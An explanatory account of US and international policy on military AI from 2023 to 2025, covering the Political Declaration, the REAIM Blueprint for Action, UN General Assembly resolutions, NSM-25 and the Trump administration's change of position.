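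The table supports a less favourable view. The loss of words such as "all" and "only" may matter little, since unlawful use remains unlawful whatever the declaration contains. The change to the provision on deactivating systems is more substantial. Under the February text, states should design their systems so that people can deactivate them, but in the November text that ability is only an example of what a state might do. The introduction also became looser. In February, the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applied the measures "across the life cycle" of a system, while the November version applied them "at relevant stages".

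The November text keeps the commitments to continue discussing the practices and to promote them, in a separate list. Depp mistakenly wrote that the new version had abandoned both. It does omit the earlier suggestion that states discuss how to apply the practices when they export military AI.

The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is more surprising, because this is the main American standard for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had just kept it in its reissued directive. The November text, which the United States promoted, still calls for training so that users can make "context-informed judgments", but it sets no level of human judgment over the use of force. Steene and Jenks give no reason for the change, and Depp does not mention it. One guess is that governments that preferred the phrase "human control" would not accept the Pentagon's wording, and the drafters found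 it easier to omit both.

### The lost statement on nuclear weapons

The February statement said that humans should keep control of, and stay involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. It therefore covered the information that reaches a president as well as the order to launch. Defense One called this one of the declaration's key aspects when the United States announced it.

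Depp says the deletion was made because many of the states about to endorse the text did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He names no governments and cites no official, but the account is plausible. Austria and New Zealand, which both endorsed the declaration, belong to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Such states might think that promising to keep humans in charge of a nuclear launch would mean accepting that someone may launch nuclear weapons.

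The Duke commentary had identified a different problem with the statement. Lawyers often assume that a text which mentions one thing deliberately excludes others, so a demand for human control over nuclear weapons alone could suggest that other weapons don't need it. The deletion removed both that implication and the demand for human control over nuclear weapons.

American policy on nuclear weapons stayed the same. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment jointly. In May 2024 Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, invited China and Russia to join them. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, according to Nordot. President Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, affirmed in November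 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Congress put a version of the principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

The deletion therefore made little difference to the United States itself, but it removed a way to influence other nuclear powers. Depp pointed out that India, Pakistan and Israel had neither made a similar promise nor endorsed the declaration, and suggested that Washington pursue the matter with them and with the other permanent members of the Security Council. Kahn also recommended a separate agreement among nuclear powers.

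### From one endorser to more than fifty

In February 2023 the United States was alone. At the end of October, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* still reported that no other endorsers had come forward publicly. The numbers then rose quickly:

- On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group. Steene and Jenks count 32 states and Kahn 31, probably because one figure includes the United States.
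- By 13 November, 45 other countries had joined, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, which made 46 with the United States. A week later the Pentagon's news service gave a total of 47, in an article by Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.
- In January 2024 Kahn counted 49.
- In March 2024 the total reached 54, according to Akin Gump.
- In May 2024 Nordot reported that the United States and 54 other countries had endorsed the text.

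The list went beyond the usual American allies to include Singapore, Bahrain, Malawi, Liberia, Libya and the Dominican Republic, as well as Ukraine, which was already using AI-guided drones in its war with Russia. It did not include China, Russia, India or most Arab states. It also lacked Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where Depp expected the United States to want to base autonomous systems. He worried that allies who had not agreed on how to use military AI might later refuse to let their forces work with American systems they considered unsafe.

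China had endorsed the Call to Action but not the American declaration. Analysts told Wang that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its own military options. The declaration gave Washington the contrast it had wanted, but left China, its main competitor, outside the group that would develop the measures.

### The follow-up commitments and the March 2024 meeting

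The measures are things that states "should" do. A separate list contains six things that endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they implement it;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure that militaries use AI responsibly and lawfully;
- keep discussing with one another how to develop, deploy and use military AI responsibly and lawfully;
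- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums, without prejudice to discussions already under way there.

"Will" sounds firmer than "should", but neither word creates a legal obligation. Each state decides what information is appropriate to release, so outsiders cannot rely on the promise to release information to check on governments. A state could also support REAIM as one of the "other appropriate efforts" without endorsing every text a summit produces.

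The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, at the University of Maryland. The meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump. Breaking Defense reported that 46 of those countries had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers, so eight of the 54 endorsers did not attend. Before the meeting, a State Department official told Breaking Defense that the agenda covered every military use of AI, from uncrewed weapons to maintenance and personnel management. The official hoped that countries with little military AI would work out their policies before they bought it.

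Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the declaration should be "not just a piece of paper". The endorsing states set up three working groups for the following year and divided measures B to J equally among them.

| Group | Chairs | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
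| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias |

Mortelmans said the United States took the technical group because it had the most to offer there. The model for the group's work was probably the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, presented it to the delegates. He wanted to move from general principles to benchmarks, tests and measurements that a military could use to show it was following the principles.

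The State Department planned a meeting every year, hosted by different countries, with smaller workshops and war games in between. The delegates left Maryland without choosing a place for the next meeting. By February 2026 the process had stopped, and Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM take over some of its training and support for other countries.

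### Was it a way to head off a treaty?

An official of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine the effort to negotiate a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, but it also traced the American motive to the debate in the Geneva expert group.

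At least one supporter welcomed the declaration for much the same reason that the campaigners criticized it. The Duke commentary praised it as an "admirable step to preempt attempts to regulate" the technology in ways that would not serve American interests. It also advised the United States to keep opposing a treaty and to avoid limits beyond those the law already requires. Its author was not speaking for the government, so the commentary does not prove what officials intended.

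The State Department official who spoke to Breaking Defense before the March meeting denied that the process was an attempt to bypass the UN talks, and said that disagreement there should not stop states from making progress elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues reported that by the end of 2024, after more than a decade of talks, states in Geneva had not agreed even on a working description of the weapons they were discussing. In barely a year, more than fifty states had endorsed the declaration and begun practical work on testing and training. The declaration also covered decision support systems, which the Geneva talks did not.

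The official's answer is convincing for those systems but much weaker for autonomous weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that a clear majority of states wanted a binding agreement. The United States opposed one, and under the consensus rule its opposition helped cause the stalemate that its officials then cited. The declaration doesn't fill the gap either, because it neither prohibits weapons that target people nor limits how long or how widely a weapon may search.

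The United States also remained involved in the Geneva talks. In May 2023 it joined six other states in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, which included prohibitions drawn from existing law, but the Geneva group did not adopt them. Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules, endorsed the declaration and chaired its group on oversight while continuing to support a treaty. A month after the Maryland meeting, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, with representatives from 144 countries.

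It is harder to tell whether the declaration set working standards or only recorded what its endorsers already believed. Depp warned that talking only to countries that agree does little to change anyone's behaviour. Kahn, who thought more highly of the declaration, wrote that states still needed a way to measure their progress. The three working groups might have developed one, but they had only ten months before the American administration changed.

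## Seoul, the United Nations and the Biden memorandum, 2024

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, six months after the Maryland meeting on the Political Declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, who had announced that declaration in The Hague, led the American delegation, according to the US State Department (2024). More than 90 states sent representatives, and 61 supported the summit's document, the Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The supporters included the United States and also the Philippines, which had not endorsed the Political Declaration.

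Roughly 30 states that attended, including China, did not endorse the text, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel also declined, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

### The 20 points of the Blueprint for Action

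The Blueprint, REAIM (2024), is not legally binding. Its 20 points form three groups.

Points 1 to 6 are about peace and security. The endorsing states recognise that AI can make attacks more precise and help to verify arms control agreements, but could also lead to an arms race, miscalculation and escalation. They name five applications that may deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Call to Action of 2023 did not contain the word "weapon". The endorsing states also say that states should keep irresponsible actors from acquiring military AI, and keep anyone from using AI to help spread weapons of mass destruction.

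Point 5 adds that humans must keep "control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Almost the same sentence had been dropped from the Political Declaration ten months earlier. The Blueprint qualifies it with "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which looks like an attempt to reassure the states that, according to Depp, had wanted the sentence removed.

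Points 7 to 12 are about how militaries should use AI. They call for national strategies and rules, legal reviews, testing, training and exchanges of good practice. Point 9 contains the main principles:

- AI should be ethical and human-centred.
- Militaries must apply it lawfully.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that come from bias.
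- Humans should stay appropriately involved, including through "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force".
- The relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces.

The United States accepted the word "control" here, although the Pentagon had deleted several references to it from its own directive the year before. It could probably do so because the phrase commits governments to very little. A measure can "relate to" control without giving anyone control, and governments that prefer "judgement" could cite the other half of the phrase.

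Points 13 to 20 are about future talks. They call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", help for developing countries and more discussion of how militaries handle data. Point 19 names the Political Declaration and the Geneva expert group among the efforts that should complement one another.

The Blueprint lists types of measures, such as testing protocols and national oversight, but describes none of them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was therefore generous in telling Lee that it was more concrete than its predecessor and laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. Only three of its 20 points begin with "commit", and they commit states to more discussion, more cooperation on building expertise, and continued dialogue. Harjani complained in RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Blueprint gave no guidance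 on implementation and that no institution existed to carry it out.

Endorsement therefore required little change from the United States. The Pentagon already had legal reviews, testing rules, AI principles and a policy of human control over nuclear decisions. Point 12 also stressed that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation.

### Why China did not endorse it

Just Security attributes China's refusal mainly to the sentence on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese government did not confirm this. According to Fox News, when reporters pressed Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, she described China's general principles for AI without saying why it had not backed the text. In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the state-run Global Times accused foreign media of hyping the matter and also gave no reason.

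The circumstantial evidence fits the nuclear explanation. China had endorsed the Call to Action, which did not contain the nuclear sentence, and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had previously disclosed that China was unwilling to make such a commitment. But the Blueprint was also more specific than the Call to Action in other ways, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributed the refusal more vaguely to "strategic reasons".

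### General Assembly resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN that autumn. The General Assembly had never before adopted a resolution on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). More than 60 delegations sponsored the draft resolution, which the First Committee approved in November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reported that North Korea and Russia voted against it, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. China neither voted against the draft nor abstained.

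The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States supported it but voted against the follow-up resolution a year later.

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Most of the resolution encourages states to study the technology's effects, hold exchanges about it and, voluntarily, share what they learn with developing countries. The introduction repeats the Blueprint's phrase about measures that relate to human judgment and control, but the resolution does not mention nuclear weapons, REAIM or the Political Declaration.

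The resolution's practical effect came from three provisions. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report within a year on those views and on existing proposals for norms. It also asked him to invite views from companies, scientists, campaigners and the Red Cross. Finally, it put the subject on the agenda for 2025, so states would have to debate it again.

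The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons on 2 December, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

### What NSM-25 ordered

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (White House, 2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Much of it is about adopting AI faster. It contains orders to recruit foreign experts, build computing facilities, simplify procurement and protect American laboratories from spies. It warns that without "responsible speed", a phrase Jenkins had used in The Hague, the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors".

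The memorandum applied to the intelligence agencies, and to any other agency that used AI in a national security system, which roughly means a government computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons. That included the Pentagon, and also the CIA, which Directive 3000.09 does not reach. The detailed limits are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

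- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion;
- detect people's emotions, unless there is a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of staff who consent;
- infer a person's religion, sexual orientation, political identity or similar traits from biometric data alone;
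- estimate the civilian casualties and other collateral damage of an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning to readers;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

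The list of "prohibited" uses is less strict than it sounds. Two items forbid only what was already unlawful, and the item on casualties allows a use of AI under certain conditions. The nuclear item is firmer. It is similar in scope to the sentence in the Blueprint, but unlike that sentence, it was binding on American agencies.

### "High-impact" uses and who had to report them

Other uses were allowed only with extra safeguards. An agency had to treat AI as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to interests such as national security, human rights or safety. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact when used for certain activities, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, handling sensitive chemical, biological or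 nuclear materials, and deploying malicious software that rewrites itself or spreads without human oversight.

Although the examples don't include software that gives an officer a list of buildings to strike, it probably meets the general definition because the officer would rely on it for decisions that could kill civilians. If it does, the Pentagon would have to record the software's purpose, benefits and risks and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. It would also have to check the data and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone outside the development team would evaluate it. Officers would need training, including in how to avoid trusting the software too much. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the Pentagon should not use it.

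The loitering munition, by contrast, would still go through the senior review, because the framework leaves AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year at a time, and renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which a military at war could presumably often argue. The waiver clause did not extend to the prohibited uses. The main reporting duties in the two documents were:

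| Who reported | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, the State Department and five other bodies | Their work under the memorandum | The president | Within 270 days, then yearly for at least five years |
| Every agency covered | An inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers | The national security adviser | Yearly |
| Chief AI officers | Each waiver granted or revoked, with reasons | The head of the department and the national security adviser | Within three days |
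| The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence | The number of waivers | The public | Yearly |
| Officials for privacy and civil liberties | Their oversight of AI | The head of the agency, and the public where secrecy allowed | At least yearly |

Outsiders would have learned how many waivers the Pentagon had issued, but not necessarily which systems they covered. They also could not have sued to enforce either document, since both state that they create no enforceable rights.

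The White House framework stated that military use of AI "shall adhere to the principles and measures" of the Political Declaration. This turned a political promise to other states into an order to American officials, though the loose wording of the measures still left them a lot of room. The White House memorandum also required the State Department to write a strategy, within 120 days, for promoting the declaration's measures abroad.

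That deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The safeguards for high-impact uses were due in April and the reports to the president in July. Biden's administration could therefore complete only the early steps, such as appointing chief AI officers within 60 days. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after China had declined to endorse the Blueprint. Both presidents said it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. Both accounts also mention a need for prudence and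 responsibility in developing military AI. China's main readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes the nuclear statement but omits the statement on military AI.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could let AI analyse its radar data, judge whether missiles were on the way and rank the possible responses, all without a human check, and still be consistent with the statement as long as a person made the final choice. The Blueprint would not allow that, because it also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. The statement's narrower scope may be why Xi accepted it in Lima after his government had refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul.

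Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not explain the change when a reporter asked about Seoul. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he said the statement was the two countries' first of its kind and called it a basic principle to build on. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a longer-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in this area. He declined to predict further steps and said he had received no assurances that the Trump administration would uphold the statement. RSIS pointed out that the two governments signed no formal agreement.

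### American commitments as of January 2025

International humanitarian law bound the United States throughout. None of its more specific commitments on military AI was a treaty. Only Congress could repeal the provision in the defence act, but the executive branch could rewrite or stop supporting the others on its own.

| Date | Commitment | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Eleven principles on autonomous weapons, with the other members of the Geneva convention | Political |
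| February 2020 | The Pentagon's five AI principles | Internal policy |
| 2022 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, in the Nuclear Posture Review and jointly with Britain and France | National policy and a political promise |
| October 2022 | Joint statement on autonomous weapons, with about 70 states | Political |
| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, as reissued | Binding on the Pentagon, which must tell Congress of changes |
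| February 2023 | Call to Action | Political |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, in its final version | Political towards other states; from October 2024 also an order to American agencies |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Political |
| October 2024 | NSM-25 and its framework | Binding on the agencies covered, until a president changed it |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons | Political, with no signed text |
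| December 2024 | Provision on human control of nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Part of a statute |
| December 2024 | Vote for resolution 79/239 | A recommendation to states, with instructions only for the UN itself |

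## The change of position in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's copy of *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, part of the federal code. The revocation did not end any American commitments on military AI. Policy on those commitments shifted over the following months, without any single announcement.

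### What Executive Order 14179 told agencies to undo

Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. The president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

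The order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", had a limited effect on military AI. It does not mention weapons, the Pentagon or diplomacy, and the review it ordered covered only measures taken under Biden's order of October 2023. That excluded the Pentagon's AI principles, which date from Trump's first term, and Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had reissued nine months before Biden's order. It also excluded the Political Declaration, which the United States had launched before Biden's order. The review did cover NSM-25, because Biden's order had called for such a memorandum, but Trump did not replace it until June 2026.

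The January 2025 order introduced a new test for judging rules, which was whether they got in the way of American dominance. It contained no instruction to drop a rule on weapons. Biden's officials had also wanted to stay ahead of rivals, but they spoke of "responsible speed", a qualification that the new order does not include.

### The Paris AI Action Summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February, was mostly about civilian AI. Its main text, a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, was the first international document drafted since Trump's return, according to Worldcrunch. DW's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". About 60 countries signed, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign and are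 absent from the list of signatories in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*.

Neither government immediately explained its refusal, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The best guide to the American reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* reproduces. Vance told the other leaders that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) highlights his wish for American AI to be the "gold standard worldwide", a phrase American diplomats used again at the UN that autumn. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would foster AI rather than strangle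 it, according to AP News' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025).

Vance also warned of authoritarian systems that infiltrate other countries and steal their information. He did not name China, but Worldcrunch took him to mean it, and reported that he had left the previous evening's official dinner just as the Chinese vice premier was about to speak.

Vance's complaint about regulation doesn't fit the Paris statement well, since the statement regulated nothing. Sofia Romansky, an analyst at a Dutch research centre, pointed out in HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* that it established no concrete governance measures. The wording alone may have put the Americans off. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada ties AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and in the autumn the United States told a UN committee that references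 to these goals had "no place" in a report on cyber security. Worldcrunch described a deeper difference in worldview. Either way, the administration had shown within a month of taking office that it would refuse a non-binding text.

France also used the summit to issue the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. According to *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a paper France later sent to the UN, the declaration's central promise was that states would not let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Romansky counted 26 signatories, "primarily European", and France later put the number at 28.

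The United States very probably did not join the weapons text. Neither France nor Romansky names the signatories, but Romansky had just mentioned that the United States was absent from the civilian statement, and she would almost certainly have mentioned it if the United States had signed this one.

But its absence is weak evidence of a change under Trump, because the Pentagon had avoided the phrase "human control" for years, including under Biden. The substance would have been easier to accept than the phrase, since a weapon that meets Directive 3000.09 already operates within limits that a commander has set. Biden's diplomats had worked around the word "control" in Seoul and might have done so again in Paris.

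### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The plan's defence recommendations are mainly about using more AI, sooner. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls on the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". It says the Pentagon should build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, list the tasks it most wants to automate, and sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had made a similar case at his confirmation hearing. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes him as saying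 it would be a shame to lead in these technologies without putting them to use for the troops.

But the plan also tells the Pentagon to keep refining its frameworks and toolkits for responsible AI, and recommends research to make AI systems more predictable, because unpredictable ones are hard to use where lives are at stake. In the summer of 2025, then, the administration still supported, at home, the kind of work that Pentagon officials had presented to other governments in Maryland. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy was different in tone.

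The plan is much harsher about international bodies, including the UN. In passages quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, it criticizes Chinese influence in them, "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It does not recommend leaving these bodies, but calls for American diplomats to use their position to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

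The advice to stay and argue doesn't by itself explain a vote against the draft resolutions at the UN that autumn. A diplomat could have followed it by negotiating over the drafts, or by voting for them and stating objections to particular paragraphs. The description of what such bodies produce is a better explanation, since critics could easily see a declaration on responsible military AI as another vague code of conduct.

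### What became of the Political Declaration

Just Security reports that the Political Declaration process, which the State Department had convened, "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. The declaration was an American initiative that Washington had wanted partly because it was outside the UN, so it might have suited the new administration.

The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration. No official statement seems to support the claim, repeated on some websites, that the Trump administration reaffirmed it. The text contains no procedure for leaving, and a government that has lost interest in a voluntary declaration can stop working on it. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN Secretary-General's June 2025 report on military AI still listed the declaration among state-led initiatives.

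The United States seems to have given up at least two of the six things that endorsing states said they "will" do: continuing discussions with the other endorsers and promoting the measures to the rest of the world. It may well have kept following many of the measures at home, since the Pentagon's own rules already required legal reviews, testing and senior oversight. American agencies may even have formally remained under orders to follow them until Trump replaced NSM-25. Because nobody withdrew, a later administration could restart the meetings without endorsing the text again.

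### Three resolutions at the United Nations

The First Committee voted on three drafts about military AI in the autumn of 2025, and the General Assembly adopted all of them on 1 December.

Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, followed up the resolution that the United States had supported in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, proposed both resolutions, and the 2025 one had 66 co-sponsors. Resolution 80/57 was Austria's latest resolution on autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/23, a new proposal from Mexico, was about AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons.

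The committee results below come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the Assembly results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Each result lists votes for, votes against and abstentions. The United States voted against all three resolutions in the Assembly.

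| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | US vote in 2024 | Who else voted against in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | For | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | For | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | No such resolution | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom |

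Sources disagree on how many states voted for the draft on military AI in committee. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 166 instead of 163.

On the first two resolutions, the United States voted with Russia and North Korea, and no NATO ally voted the same way. Poland, Türkiye and China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons. China neither opposed the resolution on military AI nor abstained on it, even though it had declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul.

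The change on autonomous weapons is curious because the 2025 resolution was less demanding than the 2024 one, which the United States supported. The 2024 resolution set up two days of consultations in New York, while the 2025 resolution only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges". It also calls on the members of the Geneva convention to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Five states voted against the paragraph containing that call in the Assembly, more than opposed any other paragraph put to a separate vote, and none opposed the one on further exchanges. Reaching Critical Will doesn't record which states voted against it, but a government that opposes a treaty has an obvious reason to object to a reference to future negotiations. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shift to several causes, including the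 new administration in Washington, geopolitical tension and objections to the text itself.

The American vote against the nuclear resolution is weak evidence of a change under Trump, because a Biden administration might easily have voted the same way. The resolution demands that humans control and oversee all systems for commanding and communicating with nuclear forces, whether or not the systems use AI. In Lima, Biden and Xi had covered only the decision to launch. Klare attributes the American vote to the same outlook that led the country to oppose the resolution on military AI. But France and the United Kingdom, which had joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, also voted against the nuclear resolution, and the three governments explained their votes together in the committee. Just Security points out that no state with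 nuclear weapons supported it.

The votes on AI were also part of a wider change in how the United States acted in the committee. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists several texts on which the United States broke with earlier practice. It called for a vote on the resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the committee had adopted without a vote since 2020, and then voted against it with Israel. It did the same with resolutions on environmental norms in arms control and on disarmament and development, and it was the only country to oppose the resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests. Some of the American opposition to the military AI resolution may therefore have had little to do with AI.

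### The American explanation of vote

The American delegation gave its reasons after the committee vote. Its *Explanation of vote* has only two paragraphs on military AI, and most of the argument is about the UN.

According to the statement, the Trump administration "will reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The statement applies this rule to the resolution, which it says "risks starting down" a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters". The delegation also argued that letting the UN decide how AI develops would hold back innovation and amount to a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

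The second paragraph is more conciliatory. The delegation thanked the sponsors for engaging with it and called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI in every domain, including the military. As evidence, it pointed out that the Pentagon was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It welcomed discussions with other nations "outside the UN".

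The delegation did not criticise any provision of the resolution. It did not dispute that international law applies to military AI, or argue that testing, human judgment or ethical principles slow a military down. It proudly cited American rules of that kind, including the principles from Trump's first term.

The claim about sovereignty is the weakest part. The resolution did not bind the United States, and a later treaty would bind it only if it chose to join. The United States had also previously treated AI as a suitable subject for the UN. In 2024 it had convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, according to Bruun and colleagues, and it had voted for the resolution that put military AI on the Assembly's agenda.

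### What the resolution created, and what might follow

Resolution 80/58 sets out its new process in two paragraphs, which UNODA quotes in full. States would hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, which UNODA scheduled for 15 to 17 June. Every member state could take part, along with international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. UNODA would then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee. The exchanges had no mandate to negotiate a text or take a decision, so they would not have required American officers to do anything differently.

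Five states voted against the resolution as a whole, but only three voted against the paragraph convening the meeting when the Assembly voted on it separately. At least two of the five therefore objected to something else in the resolution, or to its general direction. Reaching Critical Will's figures do not show whether the United States was one of these.

The delegation had written, however, about what the resolution "risks starting", and three days of talks could probably be expected to lead to more. The agenda included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", and the summary would return to the First Committee in autumn 2026, where any state could propose a larger process and the United States could not veto it.

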